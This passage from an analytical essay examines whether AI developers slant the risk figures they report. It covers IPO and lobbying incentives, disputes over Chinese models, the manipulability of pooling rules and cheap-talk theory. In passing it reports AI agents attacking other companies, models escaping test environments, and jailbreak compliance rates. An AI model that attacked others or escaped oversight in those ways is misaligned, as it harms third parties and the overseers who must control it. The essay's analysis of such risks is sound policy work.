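General warnings don't seem to have put investors off. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, which Nolan gives as between 10 and 25 percent, was public well before Anthropic's shares sold at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A finding that stopped the next release might put them off. If it cost Anthropic 12 percent of its value, as waiting alone costs the leader in the example, shareholders would lose $180 billion. We should therefore expect a company about to list to warn freely about AI in general but prefer a low risk figure for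 its own next model.

After the listing, the threat of lawsuits also discourages understatement. If an accident revealed that managers had privately believed the risk was much higher than they reported, shareholders as well as victims could sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. This status also gives directors a better legal defence if they accept a costly delay.

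### What the companies lobbied for

A company's lobbying can reveal which rules it expects to hurt it. But it may oppose a rule because it thinks the risk is low or because it thinks the cost is high, and we can't tell which from its opposition alone.

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It would require frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight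 bill introduced in House*).

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal proposals (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Took no formal side, but asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements | Opposed compulsory pre-release approval in June; asked for mandatory rules and backed independent audits in September |
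| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Circulated its own draft bill, which it has promised to revise |
| Google | Opposed it | Took no public position of its own | Signed the White House accord |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step once it was law | Signed the accord; Zuckerberg disagreed with the employees' petition |
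| xAI | Musk said California should "probably" pass it | Took no public position | Signed the accord; Musk proposed that rivals review one another's models |

SB 1047 provides the clearest record because the companies wrote letters about a specific bill. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The same week, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain of this. Meta objected that developers would hesitate to publish open models if they might be liable for what other people did with them. Musk supported the bill in a social media post, which may not have been xAI's considered position.

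SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That exempted most small competitors, so the bill would have been a poor way for the largest companies to keep them out with costly rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which is consistent with their expecting to pay for compliance themselves.

The same companies resisted the milder SB 53 much less. It requires them to publish safety policies, which they can do without delaying anything. Their positions therefore seem to depend at least as much on what a bill would make them do as on how dangerous they think AI is.

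AI companies have also funded political groups. In 2025 Meta put $20 million into a California political committee to support candidates who favour the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave the same amount to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. A donation costs more than a letter, though $20 million is a small sum for either company.

OpenAI's position on federal rules changed considerably within a few months. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman urged lawmakers in June to reject pre-release approvals and pay for testing by the Commerce Department. By September 10, the company wanted compulsory rules that included evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also endorsed independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI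 backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because a model could be required to pass an evaluation without needing a government licence. OpenAI earned its money in much the same way in September as in June, but by September its agents had attacked other companies.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Politico published in October, surprised people who expected the company to favour the toughest rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would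 also have to persuade a federal court.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its professed concern for safety. The draft bill would require a court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but critics noted that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which would make it easy for a developer to get a low risk estimate without falsifying anything.

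The government's treatment of Anthropic is another plausible explanation. Anthropic had just spent months in court with the Department of War, so it might well want a judge to approve any order against it. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording that would override state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

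Federal bills often combine several measures, which makes support for them hard to interpret. OpenAI might support the FRONTIER Act because of its audits, because it would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, or for both reasons. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that also combines a power to block dangerous models with an override of state laws.

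Google's and Meta's positions are even harder to infer, because much of their lobbying goes through trade groups such as the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), of which both are members. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, leads the industry's campaign for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company can belong to the group without agreeing with everything it advocates. The White House accord doesn't distinguish the companies either, since all five signed it.

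### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model, OpenAI sent the White House its recommendations for national AI policy. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", compared it with the telecoms company Huawei, and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI suggested that the United States and its close allies ban Chinese models that created security risks. It also asked the federal government to shield American developers from state AI laws.

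OpenAI was therefore emphasising the danger of a rival's product while seeking fewer restrictions on its own, as one would expect if it hoped a finding of high risk would stop only the rival. But OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek may have been true. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested how models responded to openly malicious requests when a tester used a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This supports the more ordinary complaint that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, although the center has its own interest in American companies' success and the test did not examine secret manipulation by the Chinese government.

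Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, raises the wider suspicion that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The labs do face this competition. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, perform near the frontier and can be freely customised, and that no American open-weight model can match them on price and performance.

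The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. American companies were warning about AI long before DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and their calls for a slowdown in September 2026 followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents. Those calls also drew attention to the dangers of American models, which is unlikely to help promote them over Chinese ones.

Audits and delays also fit poorly with the theory that companies warn of catastrophe to hold off cheap Chinese competitors. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so a law that covered only frontier models might not reach them, and Congress could not easily stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing weights. These measures would mostly burden American companies, and during a long delay the Chinese models might catch up. A company that mainly feared Chinese competition would do better to ask for bans and trade restrictions,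 as OpenAI did in 2025. Commercial interest therefore explains the lobbying on China better than it explains the warnings of catastrophe.

Every member of an all-American pool would have an interest in a high risk estimate for Chinese models, and no Chinese developer would be there to object. The House committee warns that these models can differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That may be true, but a competitor could also use it to allege a danger that no test had found, and such a claim would be hard to refute.

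### Business or belief?

Altman has described the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic as one of principle. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October interview in which he said people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and the freedom to use it, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. He said he and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation. He said he understood the view that a single lab should control such a dangerous technology and distribute its benefits, but called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic replied that its proposed rules apply only to frontier models.

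Altman's view suits a company that has made most of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions, which depend on wide public access. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers, so it can more easily restrict a model to vetted customers. But Altman may sincerely hold this view. If so, he thinks a delay does harm beyond the lost revenue, and that belief would raise OpenAI's break-even risk, as a desire for revenue would.

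The positions on SB 1047 allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. A prediction that every company selling AI would oppose a costly bill would have been right about OpenAI, Google and Meta, and wrong about Anthropic and Musk. Predicting from whether a company's leaders had warned of catastrophe would have worked for Anthropic, Musk and Meta. It would have failed for OpenAI and Google, because Altman and Demis Hassabis had both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Each method gets three out of five, though the second score is debatable because Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, not its lobbying.

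Dividing companies more finely by business model doesn't explain their positions. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their money by selling access to closed frontier models in 2024, yet they took opposite sides. Two years later, OpenAI backed independent audits while Anthropic circulated a draft that critics considered too weak, although their leaders hadn't obviously swapped basic beliefs.

Altman's changes of position are also hard to explain by how OpenAI earns money, because it sold access to closed models throughout. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate committee that an agency license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and by September 2026 his company was asking for evaluation gates. Over that time OpenAI's lead narrowed, the presidency changed hands and the company's agents attacked other companies.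 Any of these may have mattered more than how it charged its customers.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because people's beliefs helped shape the businesses. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed about safety, and then chose a corporate form and brand to match their views. Employees have also sorted themselves by their views on safety. Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. If Anthropic reported a higher risk than OpenAI did for the same danger in a pooled assessment, the difference might come partly from what each company stood to gain and partly from people who worry more having gone to work at Anthropic.

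## Do opposite slants cancel out, and can a reader detect them?

If some developers in a pool report figures that are too low and others report figures that are too high, the errors may cancel out, depending partly on how the pool combines the reports.

Suppose five developers honestly put the risk at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 percent. The mean and the median (the middle figure) are both 6 percent. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five figures multiplied together, is 5.8 percent. The table shows how each result changes if the developer at 8 percent reports a different figure.

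| What the developer at 8% reports | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (honest) | 6% | 6% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 6% | 8.4% |
| 0.001% | 4.4% | 5% | 0.97% |

A plain average of small probabilities is easier to push up than down, because a developer whose estimate is 8 percent can raise it by up to 92 points but lower it by only 8. The geometric mean is easier to push down because it depends on ratios. Reporting 50 percent instead of 8 multiplies the developer's figure by about six, while reporting 0.001 percent divides it by 8,000. If the developer reported exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others reported.

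If two developers slant in opposite directions, with the one at 8 percent reporting 50 percent and the one at 4 percent reporting 0.001 percent, the mean becomes 13.6 percent, the median stays at 6 percent, and the geometric mean is 1.6 percent. If a pooled estimate above 5 percent triggers a delay, the same five reports lead to a delay when pooled by the mean and a release when pooled by the geometric mean.

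The choice of average can give one developer control of the result. In a pool of five that uses the mean, one developer can trigger the delay by reporting more than 25 percent, even if the other four report zero, but no developer can prevent it alone. Under the geometric mean, any developer can prevent a delay by reporting zero. If the other four report 1 percent, however, a developer can't force a delay, because even a report of 100 percent would raise the result only to 2.5 percent.

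No neutral rule settles whether to use the arithmetic or the geometric mean. The geometric mean is an ordinary average taken on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 percent to 2 is as big as the step from 10 to 20. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that averaging experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity would mean little if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale were arbitrary. The same is arguably true of small probabilities. The median avoids this problem because it only requires ranking the estimates.

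### What the median can and can't prevent

The median also removes one reason to exaggerate. A developer that wants a result of 8 percent when the median is 6 gains nothing by reporting 50, because a report of 8 is already above the median. Moulin (1980) proved in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* that, among rules that treat all members alike and never pick a result when another would suit everyone better, only medians give nobody a reason to misreport. These medians may include a few fixed ballots alongside the members' own.

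A pool can lean towards caution by adding fixed ballots. If it adds two fixed ballots of 10 percent to honest reports of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 percent, the median rises from 6 to 7 percent. Two of the five developers could then bring about a delay, but they still couldn't gain by exaggerating the figure they want.

Moulin's result requires that the possible outcomes lie along one line, and that each member has a favourite and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. Members in the theorem report the outcome they want, which may not be what they believe. A developer that believes the risk is 8 percent may want a pooled figure of 5 percent or less so that it can release its model. If it reports 5, the median of the five figures falls from 6 to 5, which no longer exceeds the trigger. The median limits the effect of wild exaggeration, but here a smaller lie is enough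 than under the mean, where the developer would have had to report 3 or less.

Laraki and Varloot's *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) extends Moulin's approach to experts who each submit a probability for each possible outcome, such as a small, a large or a very large volcanic eruption. It is meant for decisions that depend on the chance of crossing some threshold, when nobody can pay experts for accuracy because the event is far off or potentially catastrophic. Under its rules, an expert can't misreport to bring the pooled probability of crossing any threshold closer to their own estimate. That protects a pool from experts who want their own opinion to prevail, but not from a developer that wants a result it doesn't believe.

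With a fixed trigger, taking the median of five reports is equivalent to a majority vote on whether to delay. Opposite slants therefore cancel only if the two camps are about the same size, which they aren't in a pool of one leader and four followers. In the earlier example, when only the leader has to wait, all four followers want a delay even if they think the model is safe, and they outvote the leader. When everyone has to wait, the leader's break-even risk is 3 percent and each follower's is 7 percent. If all five believe the risk is 6 percent, only the leader wants a delay, and the followers outvote it. If the reports were averaged instead, the leader could get the delay by reporting 26 percent.

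Pooling answers to several linked questions creates a further difficulty, even if every answer is honest. In the table below, three hypothetical developers each estimate the chance that a model has a dangerous ability and the chance that, if it does, someone uses it to cause a catastrophe.

| | Chance of the ability | Chance of catastrophe if it has the ability | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 60% | 5% | 3% |
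| Developer B | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer C | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 4% |

The median estimate of overall risk is 4 percent, which allows the release. But the median answers to the two separate questions multiply to 10 percent, which means a delay. Whoever chooses the calculation may be deciding the outcome. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked, some member will sometimes be able to manipulate any rule that accepts every consistent set of answers, treats the members alike, favours no answer over another and always gives consistent results.

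### What a reader gains from a second biased report

A regulator that doesn't have to average the assessments can allow for each developer's interests, as the listener does in Crawford and Sobel's model. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser to that model. Both advisers know the facts, and they speak in turn and hear each other. The regulator knows how far each adviser's preferences differ from its own.

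If both advisers lean the same way, the regulator can do no better than to listen only to the less biased one. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, converted to delays of zero to twelve months, one adviser wants a delay 0.3 months longer than the right length and the other wants one 1.3 months longer. If the regulator consults only the first, its typical error is about 1.1 months. In the best arrangement they find in which both advisers' statements affect the decision, the error is about 1.9 months. Whoever speaks first can exaggerate slightly, confident that the other will go along, so the regulator can rely only on less precise statements. The same reasoning applies to advisers who both want shorter delays.

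Advisers who lean in opposite directions can help a great deal. Suppose the right delay is six months, but a leader wants less and a follower wants seven. The leader speaks first, and the regulator follows its advice unless the follower recommends a delay at least two months longer than the leader's.

If the leader honestly says six months, the follower would have to say at least eight to overrule it. The follower wants seven, so eight is no better for it than six, and it has nothing to gain by objecting. If the leader says five, the follower can say seven and get exactly what it wants. The leader then gets seven months instead of the six it would have got by being honest, so it tells the truth, however short a delay it would have liked. This works whenever the right delay is under ten months. Above that, the follower's threat fails because the regulator can't impose more than twelve. The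 published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), finds that the regulator can learn the whole truth if the advisers can also rebut each other in a longer debate.

The regulator in this example learns the truth because each adviser can punish the other's lie. It would learn much less by averaging their statements. If a leader always asked for no delay and a follower always asked for twelve months, the average would be six months whether the model was harmless or deadly. That figure would look balanced but give the regulator no information about the model's risk.

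Krishna and Morgan call an adviser an extremist if its bias is at least half the range, which is six months here. Two extremists are useless even when their biases are opposed, and adding an extremist who speaks last doesn't help. A follower that wants the leader stopped regardless of the evidence is an extremist, so a regulator that consults it should hear from it first and from someone with a milder bias last.

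The advisers in this model know all the facts, but a follower knows little about a leader's unreleased system and may be unable to tell whether the leader's figure is a lie. Real developers may also know different things, so a second report could be useful even if it comes from a company with the same bias. The model fits best when rivals have tested each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or when the question is about the whole field.

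### When nobody knows who is slanting

A reader may not know whether a developer slants its risk assessment, or in which direction. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study investors who can't tell whether a financial analyst is honest or wants to talk up a stock. Any doubt about the analyst's incentives prevents even an honest analyst from conveying everything they know. Under some conditions, an honest analyst can convey bad news credibly, but never good news.

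Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and a regulator thinks a developer reporting on its own model is equally likely to be honest or to report "low risk" whatever it finds. If the developer reports high risk, the regulator can be sure the model is dangerous. If it reports low risk, the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger falls only from 20 percent to 11. An honest developer with a safe model can't lower that estimate further, because a dishonest developer would submit the same report.

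The pattern reverses when a follower reports on a leader's model, because the regulator suspects exaggeration. If the follower is equally likely to be honest or to report high risk every time, a report of high risk raises the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger from 20 percent to only 33 percent. But the regulator can believe a report of low risk. The most credible statements are therefore those against the speaker's interest, such as a leader's warning that would stop its own release or a follower's assurance that the leader's model is safe.

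Some readers do make this adjustment. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, tested a similar theory on a large set of earnings forecasts. The evidence supported the theory's predictions that investors react more to bad news than to good, and that the difference is greater when they are more suspicious of the analyst.

Other readers don't adjust for slant. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) used trading records from 1993 to 2002, when only 4.5 percent of analysts' recommendations were negative. Large investors treated "hold" as a hint to sell, and they discounted praise from analysts whose banks had helped the company issue shares. Small investors took the advice literally and lost money. A technical agency might adjust for slant in a pooled assessment, while legislators and the public might take it literally.

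Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that analysts with a conflict of interest slanted their recommendations further upward when more competing analysts covered the same stock. Adding members to a pool may therefore not reduce a slant.

Suspicion can also cause readers to dismiss a true warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two competing labs that each run a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab suspects that its rival's evidence inflates the risk, it won't act on that evidence. The paper also describes a "hysteresis trap", in which labs afraid of losing their place in the race require too high a level of risk before they act, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

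The paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by selectively disclosing results to make a warning look more severe. For example, suppose a lab announces one test in advance, and the test is as accurate as the careful developer described earlier. It wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, and half of its alarms are correct. Now suppose the lab runs ten independent tests of the same accuracy and publishes only the worst result. A safe model will produce at least one alarm 65 percent of the time, so a rival that sees an alarming result and knows how it was selected should put the chance of danger at only 15 percent. The rival will respond the same way if it merely suspects selection, even if the lab selected nothing.

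According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. This is a problem for a leader, because the rivals furthest behind are the least able to check a warning about an ability that only the leader's model has. The leader could let them reproduce the result, but doing so would reveal more about its progress. Nobody could confirm a 7 percent chance of catastrophe the way software maintainers could confirm the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

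### Does the company act on its own figure?

A reader can judge a report by comparing it with what the developer does. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist warned against continuing at full speed, and the company said the same day that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Two days later, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A sceptic could conclude that the company didn't believe its own warning.

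But a company's decision to carry on is weak evidence of what it believes, as it was in Anthropic's case, and so is its response to an alarming event. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that even a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow a race unless it changed what the racers stood to gain or lose, and that those who trusted their own system more than a rival's might speed up. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes another model in which firms that can quickly detect whether a rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before they stop too, so a company in that position could keep going while fully believing its own warning.

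Cheap precautions reveal more about what a company believes. Suppose a security measure would cost the leading developer 0.5 percent of its value and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe it out. The measure is worth buying if the risk is above 1 percent. A company that reports 10 percent and doesn't buy it probably doesn't believe its own figure. A company that reports 0.1 percent and buys it may privately believe the risk is higher, although it might also want to stop thieves from copying the model. A mismatch could also come from disorganisation, and a company that knew readers were watching its precautions could choose them to match its report.

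Readers can also compare what a company tells different audiences. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, used this method to separate analysts who were sincerely too optimistic from those who were slanting on purpose. A sincere optimist should both recommend a stock and forecast high earnings. An analyst who wants to please the company and attract small investors has reason to recommend the stock but keep the earnings forecast modest, because companies like to beat forecasts and large investors watch them closely.

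Analysts whose banks had helped a company issue shares tended to combine a favourable recommendation with a pessimistic forecast. By this measure, more than half of all analysts slanted on purpose at some point. Those who had slanted on a stock did so the next time in 62 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for those who hadn't. So a past slant is only a weak sign that the next report will be slanted too.

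For AI, a reader could compare the figure a developer gives the pool with the one it gives an insurer or its own board. The figures would have to cover the same model, harm and period, or an honest developer could seem to be slanting one of them. A prospectus is a poor source for this comparison, since securities law encourages companies to list every danger. The method also can't detect a developer that gives everyone the same slanted figure.

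### Does it judge its rivals by the same standard?

A pool could ask every developer to rate every model, including its own. Here is an invented set of ratings.

| Who reports | Risk of A's model | Risk of B's model | Risk of C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Developer B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Developer C | 5% | 5% | 5% |

B gives the most pessimistic ratings but doesn't favour its own model. A rates its own model four points safer than the others, a difference that neither B nor C finds. Someone who looked only at each company's rating of its own model might suspect B of exaggerating and miss that A was judging itself more leniently.

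A may have a good explanation. It knows its own safeguards better than its rivals do, and they may be superior. The pool could check by requiring the same tests, with the same number of attempts and the same threshold, for all three models. Even then, a company that helped write the tests could have picked ones that favor its own design. For example, a developer of closed models might propose testing whether the maker can switch a model off, which may be a sensible test but is one that every open-weight model would fail.

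### Do its reports change when its position does?

If a developer's estimates depend on its interests, they should change when it takes the lead or falls behind. Plosser and Santos looked for a similar pattern in American banks and found that the same bank tended to report lower risks when its equity was low.

Suppose a developer overtakes its rivals, and over the same six months its estimate of the catastrophic risk from the whole field falls from 9 percent to 4 percent. If the other developers' estimates fell by an average of one percentage point, new evidence that everyone had seen might explain one point of the leader's drop, but the other four need another explanation. A self-interested leader would lower its estimate under a rule that stops only the leader, but would more often raise it under a rule that makes everyone wait.

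A developer usually takes the lead by building a better model, which also teaches it about the danger, so a change in its statements about risk may reflect what it learned rather than its new position. OpenAI sounded more alarmed in public during 2026, for example, but its own agents had attacked other companies that July. Plosser and Santos could also compare thousands of loans, while an AI company might change places with a rival only once a year. This method also misses a developer whose position, and therefore slant, never changes.

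For the same reason, a reader can't learn much from several reports falling just below the trigger. If a thousand developers reported between 4.8 and 5 percent and hardly any between 5 and 5.2, some of them would be understating the risk, but with only five developers, two reports of 4.9 percent could easily be honest.

### Do staff and outsiders agree with it?

Some employees know things that outsiders don't and say publicly what they think. In July, Axios quoted two OpenAI employees who had added comments to the petition for a slowdown. Leo Gao compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project. If OpenAI had told a pool that month that the risk for the whole field was negligible, those comments would have given readers reason to ask how it reached that estimate.

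Two outspoken employees may not be typical, so an anonymous poll of everyone who worked on the assessment would be better evidence. If the company submitted 2 percent and the median estimate among forty of its testers was 7 percent, a reader would want to know who had changed the figure and why. Staff who fear for their jobs may not trust a promise of anonymity, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals in October. If they agree with the company, that may be only because they share its assumptions or own its stock.

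An embedded evaluator would have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, provided its income didn't depend on the companies it judged. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's earlier study, the least biased recommendations came from analysts whose firms never did business in issuing shares. An evaluator could also receive findings that a company would hesitate to show its rivals, as with the confidential channel in Ding's model. But it sees only what the company lets it see, and if it adopts the company's tests and definitions, its agreement with the company adds little evidence.

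### A slant that everyone shares

Averaging the developers' reports can't correct a slant they all share, and comparing the reports can't reveal it. If all five developers divide their honest figures of 4 to 8 percent by three, the reports agree closely, no company favours its own model, and no company's figure changes as the competition changes. A reader might take the agreement as a sign of accuracy.

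In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at an English fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and that their median guess of 1,207 pounds was only nine pounds too high. Dietrich and List show that when estimates are independent and come from equally capable people, the median gets more accurate as the group grows, provided each person has a less than even chance of guessing too low and a less than even chance of guessing too high. Unlike the fairgoers, who had no particular reason to want a light ox, developers that all want to release their models have a reason to want a low risk estimate. Adding more of them to the pool would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

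If the reader knows whether developers are understating or overstating the risk, a different rule can correct some of the error. Dietrich and List cite work on quantile rules, which choose a figure above or below the middle. A reader who expects understatement could use the fourth-lowest of five reports instead of the third. This helps only if some of the reports are high enough. When every developer has divided its estimate by three, the fourth-lowest report is 2.3 percent and even the highest is below the trigger. If the reader has misjudged the direction, the rule makes the error worse.

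A reader could look for a common slant by asking developers to predict something that will happen soon and comparing the prediction with the result, as regulators do with banks' forecasts of trading losses. For example, the pool might predict how many times a model will escape its test environment in the next six months. Suppose the developers together predicted two escapes and six occurred. If the prediction was right and the escapes were independent, the chance of six or more would have been about 1.7 percent, and the developers would need to explain the gap. But escapes may come in clusters, and companies could argue about what counts as one. A developer could also forecast escapes honestly to earn the reader's trust, and slant only its figure for catastrophe.
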